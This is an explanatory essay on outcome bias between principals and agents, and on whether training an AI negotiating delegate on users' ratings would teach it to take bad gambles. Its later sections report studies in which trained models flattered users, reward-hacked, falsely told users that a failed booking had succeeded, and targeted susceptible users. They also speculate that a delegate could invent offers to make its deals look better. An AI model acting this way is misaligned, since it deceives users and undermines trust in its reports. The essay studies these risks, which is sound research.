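Option B is dominated by G. Its possible payoffs are 10, 5 and 0, with the same odds as G's 11, 6 and 1, so nobody who prefers more money to less should choose B, whatever their attitude to risk. But the payoffs are arranged so that B pays more than G in two of the three states.

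The principal sees the choice and the state, and then decides whether to give the agent a fixed bonus. She gives it if her opinion of his choice is positive. As with the van owner, her opinion is a mixture of what happened and what she could have expected, so she pays the bonus for G when

λ × (realised gap) + (1 − λ) × (expected gap) > 0

Suppose each extra point is worth the same to her (linear utility). In state 1 the realised gap is 11, so she always pays for G. In the other two states her opinion of G is −4λ + (1 − λ) = 1 − 5λ, which is negative if λ is above 0.2.

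A principal with a λ of 0.1 therefore pays the bonus for G in every state and never for B. With a λ of 0.3, she pays it for G only in state 1 and for B in the other two states. Her agent is then twice as likely to get the bonus if he chooses B, which she would never choose for herself.

How often each option is rewarded depends on how the payoffs line up across states. If B paid 5, 0 and 10 in the three states, its odds would be the same as before, so the principal would have no reason to value it differently. But G would now beat B in two of the three states, so even a principal who looked only at the result would reward G twice as often as B.

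Loewenfeld proves the general condition. A large enough λ creates a perverse incentive whenever the worse option beats the better one more than half the time. If the better option always loses by the same amount, the λ needed is

expected gap / (expected gap + amount lost by)

In the example this is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A small bias is enough when the two options are nearly equal in value and the better one loses by a lot. Choosing a dominant option doesn't protect the agent either, because for any option with at least three possible payoffs, each less than 50% likely, there is a dominated option that usually beats it.

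### Stars, targets and the size of a loss

B wins by 4 and loses by 11, but a yes-or-no bonus does not depend on these amounts. Suppose the principal could instead give a rating exactly equal to her opinion. If she looked only at the result, G's ratings would be 11, −4 and −4, averaging 1, while B's would average −1. Luck would make each rating noisy, but over many decisions G would come out ahead by the right amount. The same is true for any λ, because the realised gaps average out to the expected gap.

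At least in this model, the perverse incentive depends on the rating scale as well as on the bias. Most scales have a top and a bottom. A principal might start from three stars and add or remove one for each point of her opinion, but be unable to go above five or below one. If she looks only at the result, she gives one star for a loss of 11, the same as for a loss of 2. G then gets five stars in one state and one star in the other two, an average of 2.3, while B averages 3.7.

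It also matters whether the principal learns the forgone outcome. If she doesn't, she might judge the agent only by her own payoff, and be more willing to pay a bonus the more she receives. The agent then has no reason to choose B, because G is at least as likely as B to reach any given payoff. A principal can push her agent towards a dominated option only if she compares her payoff with something else that varies with the state, such as what the other option would have paid.

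That protects her only against dominated options. Suppose the van owner gives five stars for any price over £9,500 and one star for anything less. Her broker can have £9,400 for certain, or a 50% chance of £9,600 and a 50% chance of £7,000. The gamble is worth £1,100 less on average, but only the gamble can earn him five stars. Here she compares the price with a fixed target, so she never needs to know what the other choice would have brought her.

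### What principals paid for

Loewenfeld tested the model in 2023 at the Toulouse School of Economics, with 141 principals and 141 agents. The agents chose between pairs of options like G and B, and a virtual wheel of fortune determined the state. In one pair, the better option paid €19.98, €10.76 or €1.54, and the dominated option paid 45 cents less at each level. In the other main pairs, the difference was larger, up to €5.23.

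The principal kept the payoff and decided whether a €10 bonus went to her agent or to another agent picked at random. Of the 141 principals, 68 decided knowing only what the agent had chosen. The other 73 said what they would do for every combination of choice and state.

Principals could usually tell which option was better, and took it 94% of the time when they chose for themselves at the end. Those who set bonuses before seeing the results mostly rewarded agents for choosing well. They paid a bonus 86% of the time for the better option and 34% of the time for the dominated one.

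Those who saw the result, by contrast, paid for the better option 90% of the time when it brought them €19.98 but only 24% of the time when it brought them €1.54. They paid for the dominated option 83% of the time when it brought them €19.53 and 17% when it brought them €1.09. These figures are for the 45-cent pair, when the dominated option won in two states out of three.

Overall, agents were 6 percentage points more likely to get the bonus if they chose the dominated option, a small but statistically significant difference. Loewenfeld gives the two rates as 67% and 61%. The 67% doesn't fit the figures for the separate states, which imply a rate of at most 61%, so the size of the difference is doubtful.

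Of the 73 principals who saw the result, 22 rewarded the dominated option more often than the better one, although they chose the better one for themselves. Only six of the 68 who hadn't seen the result did so. When Loewenfeld rearranged the payoffs so that the better option usually won, the numbers were three among those who saw the result and four among those who hadn't.

Loewenfeld also expresses the 22 as 71% of principals, but this percentage is out of only the 31 or so who rewarded one option more often than the other. The other 42 or so rewarded both options equally often. Many of them may have based their rewards on how much they received. Each option paid more than €10 in two states out of three, so a principal who rewards anything over €10 gives her agent no reason to prefer either option.

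The bonuses suggest that principals did both. In the 45-cent pair, with other factors held constant, each extra euro made a bonus 1.9 percentage points more likely, and beating the other option made it 20.4 points more likely. Choosing the option the principal preferred added only 5.3 points when principals knew the result, compared with 37.7 points when they didn't.

### One biased principal or a mixed crowd

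Loewenfeld estimates a λ of 0.59 when treating the principals as a single person, but few individuals were close to that value. Among those whose λ could be estimated reliably, about 42% had a λ above 0.9 and 18% had one below 0.1.

This makes a difference to an agent who doesn't know which kind of principal he has. Suppose that in the example with G and B, a share *f* of principals look only at the result and the rest look only at the decision. If he chooses G, he gets the bonus from every unbiased principal, but from a biased one only a third of the time. His chances are

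- with G: (1 − *f*) + *f*/3 = 1 − 2*f*/3
- with B: 2*f*/3

B is therefore the better bet only if more than three quarters of principals are fully biased. A single principal with a λ of 0.59 would reward B, because her λ is well above the threshold of 0.2. But a crowd in which two thirds were fully biased and the rest unbiased would still reward G on balance, even though its average λ would be higher than hers.

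Loewenfeld estimates that either 66% or 80% of principals are fully biased, depending on whether both kinds of principal are assumed to make errors equally often. These estimates fall on either side of three quarters, which may be why the overall incentive to choose the dominated option was so small.

### Agents saw it coming, but few acted on it

Agents also guessed how often principals would pay the bonus, with a chance of winning €15 for accurate guesses. They guessed quite well, though they may have expected too much bias. Their answers implied a λ of 0.79, compared with the actual 0.59, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. In the two pairs where the options were closest in value, most agents expected to do better with the dominated option when it usually won.

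Most agents still chose the better option. Loewenfeld compared agents whose principals would learn the result with agents whose principals wouldn't, and found a clear difference in only one of eight comparisons, where the share choosing the better option fell from 82% to 69%.

Some agents may have felt obliged to do right by their principals. Others apparently hadn't thought about the bonus. They took about 15 seconds to make their first choice but 55 seconds to state what they expected principals to do, which suggests they hadn't worked that out before choosing.

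After stating their expectations, the agents chose again, and this time some of them followed the incentive. They had also taken a seven-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Among agents who expected the dominated option to pay better, those who got no questions right chose the better option in all three of their choices, while those who got all seven right chose it in 29% of their 14 choices. These are small numbers, but the share fell fairly steadily across the scores in between. Economics students were also about 30 percentage points more likely than others to act on such an expectation.

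Loewenfeld concludes that outcome bias may do the most harm when sophisticated agents work for unsophisticated principals. This is plausible, but the evidence is an exploratory analysis of a few dozen people. If the conclusion holds, choosing skilled agents could make the problem worse, because they are better at working out what their principals will reward.

An agent who can learn from experience may not need to work out which option earns the bonus more often. In one part of the 2025 follow-up, Loewenfeld matched each agent with one principal. The agent made 15 choices in each of four tasks and was told after each choice whether he had got the bonus. With a fully biased principal, he would get it about two times in three for the dominated option and one time in three for the better one, a difference he could well notice in 15 tries. He would have almost no chance of noticing a difference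 of 6 percentage points.

The principals in that part could also influence what their agents did next, so they had a reason to reward good choices. Loewenfeld expected this to weaken the bias without removing it, but seems not to have published the results yet. The University of Vienna lists Loewenfeld as one of the leaders of a three-year project, begun in October 2026, on outcome bias between principals and agents.

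### Ratings, pay and other people's results

Outcome bias can also lead agents to choose badly when neither option usually turns out better. In *Delegated risk‑taking, accountability, and outcome bias* (Gillenkirch and Velthuis, 2023), each agent served 12 clients, one at a time, choosing for each between two options with the same average payoff, one riskier than the other. The agent knew whether the client preferred high or low risk because she had already made a similar choice for herself. After he chose for her, she rated him from 1 to 7.

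In the first experiment, ratings improved agents' choices even though the ratings were biased and had no effect on pay. Agents made the choice that matched the client's preference 75.7% of the time when clients rated them, compared with 66.7% when nobody did. A matching choice raised the average rating by 1.15 points, while an above-average result raised it by 1.72.

In another version of the experiment, everyone also saw a ranking of all the clients' results. The ratings hardly changed, but matching choices fell back to 66.0%, mainly because agents took more risk. Seeing the ranking seems to have influenced the agents directly, without making their clients any more biased.

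In the second experiment, agents' pay depended on their ratings. Clients now gave very little credit for a matching choice, and less still when they could see everyone's results:

| | Client sees only her own result | Client sees everyone's results |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rating for a matching choice | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Extra rating for an above-average result | 1.78 | 2.64 |
| Choices that matched the client's preference | 76.1% | 56.5% |

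Both options had the same average payoff, so agents could choose the one they preferred with little effect on their ratings, and many did. When agent and client had different preferences, showing everyone's results cut the share of choices that matched the client's preference from 70.2% to 38.6%. When they had the same preference, the share fell only from 78.6% to 73.0%. The bias therefore probably did harm by removing the reward for doing what the client wanted.

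The way agents were paid may have contributed. In each group of 12, the agent with the best average rating earned €20, the next three earned €15, €10 and €5, the next four €2.50 each, and the last four nothing. Paying by rank can encourage risk, because an agent in the middle can gain much more by reaching the top than they can lose by falling. The pay scheme was the same whether or not clients saw everyone's results, so it can't explain the drop on its own. But agents may have treated the task more like a contest once they could see other people's results.

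Gillenkirch and Velthuis also tested whether the ratings explained the drop. They measured how much each rating seemed to reward a matching choice, after allowing for the result. Agents who had received more of this reward made more matching choices, but this explained only part of the drop, because showing everyone's results still reduced matching choices when the researchers accounted for the ratings, as one would expect after the first experiment.

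When clients saw only their own results, agents made matching choices 76.1% of the time. This was as often as in the unpaid experiment, even though the ratings now gave agents much less reason to do so. Biased ratings and pay together did no visible harm until everyone could see everyone else's results.

### When the client can't see the choice

In their third experiment, Gillenkirch and Velthuis hid the agent's choice from the client. She could still learn something about it from the result, because the high-risk option made very high and very low payoffs more likely, while the low-risk option made payoffs near the middle more likely.

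If clients were rating the agent for following their wishes, those who wanted low risk should therefore have given their best ratings to middling results. Those who wanted high risk should have rated a terrible result above a middling one, because it suggested that the agent had done as they wanted. Instead, both groups gave better ratings to better results. When clients saw only their own results, their average ratings were 2.47 for low payoffs, 4.58 for medium ones and 5.72 for high ones.

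Judging by results is defensible when clients can't see the decision, but only if they draw the right conclusion from the result. These clients treated a high payoff as a sign of a good decision even when it suggested that the agent had ignored them. Agents also learned less from the ratings than before, because an agent with a low rating couldn't tell whether his client blamed him for the payoff or suspected him of making the wrong choice.

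Showing everyone's results again increased the effect of high payoffs on ratings, but this time it didn't reduce matching choices overall. They went from 62.5% to 66.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Matching choices for clients who wanted low risk fell from 70.4% to 54.4%, so clients who wanted high risk must have got it more often. This looks more like agents taking extra risk for everyone than responding to each client's wishes. Agents were again paid by rank, which may have encouraged the extra risk.

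### Too much risk or too much caution

Outcome bias doesn't always favour risk. It tends to favour whichever option usually looks better afterwards, and that can be the bold one or the safe one. Suppose brokers are selling two vans for owners who care only about the average price. Each has an offer of £9,000:

| | If the broker refuses the offer | Average price after refusing | Better choice | Usually looks better afterwards |
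|---|---|---|---|---|
| White van | 70% chance of £9,400, 30% chance of £7,000 | £8,680 | Accept | Refuse |
| Blue van | 30% chance of £12,000, 70% chance of £8,500 | £9,550 | Refuse | Accept |

If the owners learn what would have happened either way, the white van's owner will reward the wrong choice 70% of the time when λ is above 0.44. The blue van's owner will do so when λ is above 0.52. An owner whose λ matched Loewenfeld's estimate of 0.59 would encourage too much risk with the white van and too much caution with the blue one.

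In practice, owners often don't learn what would have happened if the broker had chosen differently. If the blue van's broker accepts £9,000, the owner may never find out that another buyer would have paid £12,000. If he refuses and ends up with £8,500, she knows that refusing lost her £500. This gives brokers another reason to play safe, and it applies to the white van too, where playing safe is right.

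Loewenfeld suggests that the same reasoning may explain why managers avoid research projects with a small chance of a huge success, and why people who invest other people's money often take risks that usually pay a little and occasionally lose a lot. Both behaviours have other possible explanations, such as how firms write their contracts. The investment case is more worrying because a client can be pleased with her agent for years before a large loss occurs.

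A broker could do something similar by letting buyers drive away before their payment has cleared. Suppose buyers pay £100 more for the convenience, but one payment in 20 never arrives, which costs the owner £3,000. The practice loses her £55 per sale on average. If her λ is above 0.36, she will still prefer it after the 19 sales in 20 where the payment arrives, and there is a 60% chance that ten sales in a row will all be paid for.

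The broker might hesitate if the owner would sue him or tell everyone she knew. He has most to gain from the practice when the worst he can expect is one bad rating among many good ones, or when he will have moved on by the time a payment fails.

How much risk agents take also depends on whether principals react more to good luck or to bad luck. Agents should gamble more if principals mostly reward success, as the clients of the imaginary financial advisor did, and play safe if principals mostly punish failure.

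### Agents who expect to be punished

In his Hebrew University dissertation, *The Foresighted Outcome Effect*, Lerer (2020) studied outcome bias from the agent's side. The idea came from a joke about a pilot in an emergency who has a moment to choose between bailing out and trying to land. The pilot would rather first find out what the commission of inquiry will say, and decide accordingly.

In Lerer's first experiment, an investment game, agents chose between a sure option and a risky one, knowing that a principal could punish them. Agents who expected the principal to know the result when judging them took less risk than those who didn't. Coaches at a youth basketball club in Jerusalem did the same in scenarios from their own work, so experience with such decisions doesn't seem to remove the effect.

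Agents may play safe to stop principals from finding out what the other option would have paid. Lerer tested this by letting principals see the forgone outcome in some versions of the experiment. Agents in those versions still took less risk when they expected to be judged by results, so hiding the comparison can't be their only reason for caution.

In another experiment, principals could reward agents but not punish them, and the extra caution disappeared. This makes sense if agents are thinking about what they could lose. An agent who can only be punished gains nothing from a successful gamble and may be punished for a failed one. If he can only be rewarded, he may gain from a success. Lerer also asked people to imagine the investment game, and their estimate of the chance of losing influenced their choice more when they expected to be judged by results.

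In Loewenfeld's experiments, principals could only give a bonus, which may be one reason why agents did not shift towards safer options overall. However, all the options in those experiments were risky, while Lerer's agents could choose a sure payoff, so the two sets of experiments are hard to compare directly. Extra caution is harmful only if the principal would have wanted the agent to take the risk.

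Star ratings could act as punishments or rewards. A client who starts from five stars and takes some off when she is disappointed is much like Lerer's principals who could punish their agents, while a client who starts from three and adds stars for a good price is closer to one who gives rewards. If brokers respond as Lerer's agents did, those working for the first client will be too quick to accept £9,000 for the blue van. This is a guess, since Lerer's experiments used money, not stars.

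## Would training on users' ratings teach an AI delegate to gamble?

Training on users' ratings could teach an AI delegate to gamble, but outcome bias in the ratings isn't enough by itself to cause this. Over thousands of deals, good and bad luck can cancel out, so a delegate may still learn to make good decisions from badly biased ratings. Whether it does depends on how steeply ratings rise with the result and which results users bother to rate. Nobody seems to have tested this on a negotiating delegate, so any answer has to rely on arithmetic and research on other kinds of AI system.

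### From a rating to a change in behaviour

To train a delegate on feedback, developers usually start by having people rate how it handled a task, such as negotiating a sale. They then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings. Finally, the delegate makes many more attempts, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the delegate so that it makes high-scoring attempts more often.

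OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step in training ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them on several reward signals, and the update makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The signals reflect things like whether a response is correct and safe, and whether users like it.

No step in the training checks why a rating was high. If a user gives five stars because the buyer happened to be desperate, the update reinforces whatever the delegate did in that negotiation.

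Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the ideal result of the last step:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a delegate starts by choosing two options equally often, and the reward model predicts approval 67% of the time for the worse option and 61% for the better one. Loewenfeld reports these two rates for the bonuses of human agents. After training, the delegate chooses the worse option 57% of the time if β is 5, and 95% of the time if β is 50.

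A large number of deals reduces noise, but it also lets a delegate learn small biases in users' ratings. A human agent would need about 510 choices of each kind before a difference of six percentage points was twice its standard error, and few agents make that many comparable choices. A company with many users could collect that many quickly. A delegate also doesn't need to be as sophisticated as Loewenfeld's shrewder agents, because training reinforces whatever its users reward.

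Shapira and colleagues wanted to explain why models flatter their users, but the formula applies to any behaviour, including gambling. It also implies that moderate training changes little if the delegate almost never gambles before training, because there are hardly any gambles to reinforce.

### The case that luck averages out

The van owner sees one sale, but a developer sees thousands. Suppose every user's rating rises by the same amount for each extra pound:

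rating = a + b × price

The average rating for a way of negotiating is then a + b × the average price, so the delegate gets the best average rating by getting the best average price. A risk-neutral user cares only about the average price, so this is what she wants, even if she rates the delegate entirely by results.

An AI delegate is selling a user's bicycle, and a buyer offers £80. If the delegate holds out for more, it has a 60% chance of getting £100 and a 40% chance of getting only £40, an average of £76. A user who gives one star for every £20 will give four stars if the delegate accepts. If it holds out, she will give five stars 60% of the time and two stars 40% of the time, an average of 3.8. Only holding out, the worse decision, can earn five stars, but training on her ratings would still teach the delegate to accept because accepting earns more stars on average.

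In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from what the reward model sees. Luck is hidden context if the reward model sees the delegate's decision but not the result. They prove that a reward model fitted to numerical scores by least squares, which minimises squared errors, converges on the average score across the hidden context.

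The ratings of the imaginary financial advisor fit this argument well. Ratings given after the result, weighted by the odds of winning and losing, average 4.9 for the cautious investment and 2.8 for the bold one. People who didn't know the result rated them 4.4 and 2.4. The gap is about two points either way, even though the bold investment's rating differed by about three points between a win and a loss. A model trained on either set of averages would favor the cautious investment. This is a calculation from published averages, and nobody has trained a model on these ratings.

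We have better evidence about negotiators trained on the payoffs themselves. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to buy 802 real products from another model playing the seller. When a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was the share it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It got zero if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

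The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th rounds of training, its offers were so low that the seller kept refusing. A method that learned only from completed deals would not have penalized this, because the few deals the buyer made were excellent. But failed negotiations scored zero, which held down the average reward, and the buyer began to make more reasonable opening offers. Later it lowered them again, but by then it was more persuasive and still closed about 90% of its deals. On products it hadn't seen before, its average reward was 0.77, up from 0.01 before training.

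Against GPT-5.4 as a tougher seller, the trained buyer closed only 75% of deals, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer risked losing the deal more often, but its average reward was still more than twice as high (0.41 against 0.18).

A user who needed the product by Friday might have preferred GPT-5.4. Averaging can work for her too, but only if her ratings reflect what she cares about, so that a lost deal lowers her rating more than a bargain raises it. If her ratings changed only in proportion to price, training on them would teach the delegate to take more risk than she wants.

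### Where the rating jumps

Many real ratings don't rise in a straight line with the outcome. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't record the size of a gain or loss, so what the delegate learns depends on how good a result must be for the user to approve. The table uses invented numbers to show what the bicycle seller's delegate would learn from four kinds of rating. The last column is calculated from those numbers.

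| How the user rates | Delegate accepts £80 | Delegate holds out | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star for every £20 | 4.0 stars | 3.8 stars on average | Accepting |
| Approves of any price above £90 | Approval 0% of the time | Approval 60% of the time | Holding out |
| Approves of any price above £75 | Approval 100% of the time | Approval 60% of the time | Accepting |
| Approves if the other choice would have brought less | Approval 40% of the time | Approval 60% of the time | Holding out |

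A target of £90 works like the van owner's £9,500, because only the gamble can earn approval. The delegate would learn to hold out even if a failed negotiation left the user with no money. With a target of £75, it would learn to accept even if holding out gave a 60% chance of £1,000. Training on more deals wouldn't correct either mistake, because the approval rates in the table are already long-run averages.

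Users will have different targets, and one delegate may serve them all. If some users want more than £90 and the others are happy with anything above £75, training favours holding out when the first group makes up more than 40% of users. The other users then get a delegate that gambles for them. If the delegate can tell the two groups apart, it may learn to gamble only for the first.

The last row of the table applies only if the user learns the forgone outcome, perhaps because the other buyer tells her what he would have paid. In Loewenfeld's model, a λ of just over one sixth is enough to produce these approval rates, so she doesn't have to ignore the decision completely.

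Developers often ask people which of two attempts is better instead of asking for a score, and this also fails to record how much better it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual way of learning from such comparisons ranks options by how often they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. If users compare prices, they prefer £100 to £80 and £80 to £40. Holding out therefore wins 60% of its comparisons with accepting, and the reward model scores it higher.

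They also prove that comparisons and averages give the same ranking if luck adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option. A choice between a guaranteed price and a gamble does not meet that condition.

A developer could also get opposite lessons from the same raters by changing how it pairs the attempts they compare. Loewenfeld's dominated option, B, pays more than the better option, G, in two of three equally likely states. A rater who sees both options in the same state will therefore prefer B twice as often as G. But if the two attempts come from separate deals with independent outcomes, there are nine equally likely pairings, and G pays more in six of them.

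### When gains count more than losses

A rating can also change more steeply on one side of a reference point than on the other, without jumping at that point. Suppose the bicycle seller's reference point is the £80 offer. Holding out has a 60% chance of gaining her £20 and a 40% chance of losing her £40, so the expected gain is £12 and the expected loss is £16. Training will favour holding out if each pound gained raises her rating by over a third more than each pound lost lowers it. If losses affect her rating more than gains do, the delegate will learn to be cautious, perhaps too cautious.

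The rewards in the Tilburg investment experiment give a rough idea of how strong the incentive to gamble could be. Each extra point invested raised the agent's reward by 0.46 points after a win and had no clear effect after a loss. Since investments won one time in three, each extra point earned the agent about 0.15 points on average, so a delegate that learned from these rewards would invest everything.

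That isn't obviously wrong, since each point invested also earned the principal 0.17 points on average, and a risk-neutral principal would want everything in the risky asset. However, principals who paid before the draw didn't clearly pay more for larger investments, so they don't seem to have wanted them.

The rewards could also encourage the agent to invest when a risk-neutral principal would not want him to. If the asset won only one time in four, each point invested would lose her an eighth of a point on average. But if she still rewarded wins and overlooked the size of losses in the same way, the agent would earn about 0.12 points for each extra point he invested.

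This is an extrapolation from 33 principals, and there may be a real effect after losses even though none was clear. The ratings of the imaginary advisor suggest the opposite, because the bold investment was rated far lower on average. Perhaps people reward lucky gambles when they have winnings to share and are stricter when they only fill in a scale. If so, training on tips would teach a delegate to take more risk than training on ratings would.

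### Ratings and losses that go missing

Most users never rate anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can add to a message. About 0.1% of messages got one. The reward model learned to predict the chance of a reaction, with messages that got none treated as negative examples. In tests on real users, the version that gave this signal the most weight received 28% more Love reactions than the version without it. Optimising too hard for the reactions could also lead the model to sign off repeatedly with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because they attracted hearts.

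If users react mainly to striking results, counting silence as a negative favours risk. Suppose 2% of users send a heart when the bicycle sells for £100, 0.5% do so at £80, and nobody does at £40. Holding out, which gets £100 60% of the time and £40 otherwise, then earns a heart 1.2% of the time, while accepting £80 earns one 0.5% of the time. But whether the delegate learns to gamble could depend on whether the app also has a thumbs-down button. If 2% of users who get £40 send a thumbs-down, and the developer subtracts these from the hearts, holding out scores 0.4% and accepting still scores 0.5%.

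Averaging also needs enough attempts at the same kind of decision. In *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), language models learned to do simulated household tasks and shop in a simulated online store. The training method compared the outcomes of different actions in the same situation. In one example, eight attempts reached the same point. The model took one action in seven of them and succeeded in six of those. In the eighth, it took a different action and also succeeded. The method gave the second action more credit because its success rate was 100%, compared with 86% for the first, even though the 100% came from a single attempt.

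The problem grew during training because, as the models improved, they settled on one action and rarely tried others. The share of situations with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28%. Li and colleagues' remedy pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the average and gives less weight to comparisons in which the choice of action explains little of the variation in results. In the example with eight attempts, the action explains only about 2% of the variation. The remedy raised the success rate of the larger of their two models in the online store from 72.4% to 74.7%.

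Errors like this seem to make training erratic without pushing the delegate steadily towards gambling. They may even teach it caution. A delegate that holds out once and gets £40 will hold out less often, so it has few chances to learn that the result was unlucky. If it gets £100 instead, it will hold out again and soon learn that this doesn't always work.

Rare losses are more worrying. Letting buyers drive away before their payment cleared earned the van owner an extra £100 on most sales but lost her £55 per sale on average, and ten buyers in a row would probably all pay. A delegate trained on only a few such sales could easily learn to do the same.

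Collecting more data would solve that problem if the ratings reflected the full loss, but they may not. A user may rate the sale before she finds out that the payment never arrived. Even if she rates it afterwards, she can't give less than one star. Suppose an ordinary sale earns 4.0 stars and the extra £100 raises this to 4.2. If the payment never arrives in one sale in 20, and the user gives that sale one star, sales where the buyer drives away early average 4.04 stars. The delegate would therefore learn to let buyers drive away early, even from complete and honest ratings.

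Developers sometimes limit the effect of extreme results. *Trading-R1* (2025) describes a language model for trading shares, whose reward depends on how a share performs against the market over a fixed period, so chance affects every reward. Wrong calls are penalised more than right ones are rewarded, which discourages gambling. The reward also levels off for large price movements, which stops a few freak results from dominating the training but makes a catastrophic loss count for little more than a large one.

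### Copying whoever got lucky

Some training methods leave out failures altogether, and no amount of data fixes that. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) criticises a family of methods that had recently become popular for their simplicity. These methods train a model on records of past behaviour to predict which action a person or program took, given the situation and how well things turned out. To get good behaviour, the user asks the model to predict the action that would go with a good outcome.

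Imitating successful runs works when results follow reliably from actions. Paster and colleagues built a small gambling game where they don't. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The records contain each action equally often, so a third of the runs that ended with 1 came from the gamble. A model that imitates those runs will therefore gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, when it could have had 1 every time. The failed gambles have no effect on its choices because it imitates only the successes.

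A method that estimated the average value of each action solved the game perfectly. Paster and colleagues' own method also did. It groups runs by what the player did, averages the results in each group, and imitates the groups with good averages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a later proof that imitation based on results finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including that chance plays almost no part.

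A developer could make the same mistake with a delegate by collecting the negotiations that got five stars and training the delegate to imitate them. Suppose the delegate selling bicycles starts by holding out half the time. If users give five stars only for £100, the delegate held out in every negotiation the developer keeps. If they give five stars for £80 or more, it held out in 37.5% of the negotiations kept, although accepting is always the better choice. Repeating the process would never remove the gambling in the first case, but would gradually remove it in the second, because there holding out earns five stars less often than accepting does.

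Chance outcomes can also influence an AI agent's later choices without any training, through notes the agent writes for itself. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. A model read about an earlier attempt that had succeeded or failed by chance and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with the full record of how often each tool had worked, and chose a tool.

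After the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note. Most of the effect came from tasks where the models weren't told that failures were independent, so a recent failure might have meant that the tool was broken. Where they were told, the effect was about four percentage points, and that part is clearly a mistake.

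Lucky successes had almost no such effect. After bad luck, a delegate with a memory might therefore write itself a note to stop holding out, though good luck would not make it a gambler. But these models were learning from written records and had no users to please, so their reaction to luck is weak evidence of what users' ratings would teach them.

### Models that learned from approval

The best-known case of training on users' approval involved sycophancy, not luck. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

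The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It doesn't say how much of the shift came from these ratings alone. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and will give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

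Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. If users' approval taught a delegate to gamble, a trial that measured their approval would probably miss the problem too and show an improvement.

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help reduce flattery, but it might also make ratings depend more on luck, since users who rate later know more about how things turned out. However, in simulations reported in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied while their choices got worse.

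In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a more extreme version of the problem. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error, but they couldn't see the tool themselves. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

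Misreporting may be a bigger danger than gambling. A delegate whose users judge by results can improve its ratings by getting better results, by taking risks that usually look good, or by misreporting what happened. If the user can't check the report, misreporting is the easiest. A delegate that sells a bicycle can't easily lie about the price, since the user receives the money. But it could claim to have turned down a lower offer that nobody made, which would make the price it got look better. No study seems to have tested for this.

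Another of their tasks comes close to training on outcome-biased ratings. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings of the chatbot, so they were partly rating its advice by how things had turned out. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users into trying. But the harmful choice always turned out well in the short term, so chance played no part, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic.

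They also found that when only 2% of simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their personality and behaved properly with everyone else. By analogy, a delegate might learn to gamble only for users who seem likely to judge it by results, and its average record would then look almost normal.

The model developed these harmful behaviours within a few rounds, though it had rarely shown most of them before. So starting with a delegate that seldom gambles may not offer much protection.

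### The missing experiment

The negotiating models in recent research mostly learn from payoffs rather than users' ratings. Liu and colleagues' buyer is one example. Another is the seller in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), which receives the value of the deal to itself, or a fixed penalty if there is no deal. The seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) receives a larger reward the further the price is above its cost, up to the list price, and zero if there is no deal. Luck can still affect these rewards, but they don't depend on a user's judgment of the result. There seems to be no published experiment in which a negotiating delegate learned from outcome-biased ratings.

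A good test would use negotiations with known odds, including some where gambling is wrong and some where caution is wrong. The bicycle example could serve as the first kind. In the second kind, the delegate could again have an offer of £80, but with a 40% chance of getting £160 by holding out and a 60% chance of getting £50. Holding out would then average £94, but it would leave the user worse off 60% of the time.

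One group would say, before any result is known, which choice they would want a delegate to make for them. Their answers would set the standard for a good choice, which would allow for people who dislike risk. Other groups would rate the delegate's choices, and their pay would depend on the price so that they cared about the result. Some of these groups would be told only the choice, some the choice and the price, and some the forgone outcome as well. Half of each rating group would give a rating from 1 to 7, and the other half would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

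The researchers would then train copies of one delegate on each set of ratings, using several copies per set because results vary between training runs. They would train other copies on the prices alone, to see which mistakes occur even without human raters. Finally, they would count how often each copy made the choice that the first group wanted.

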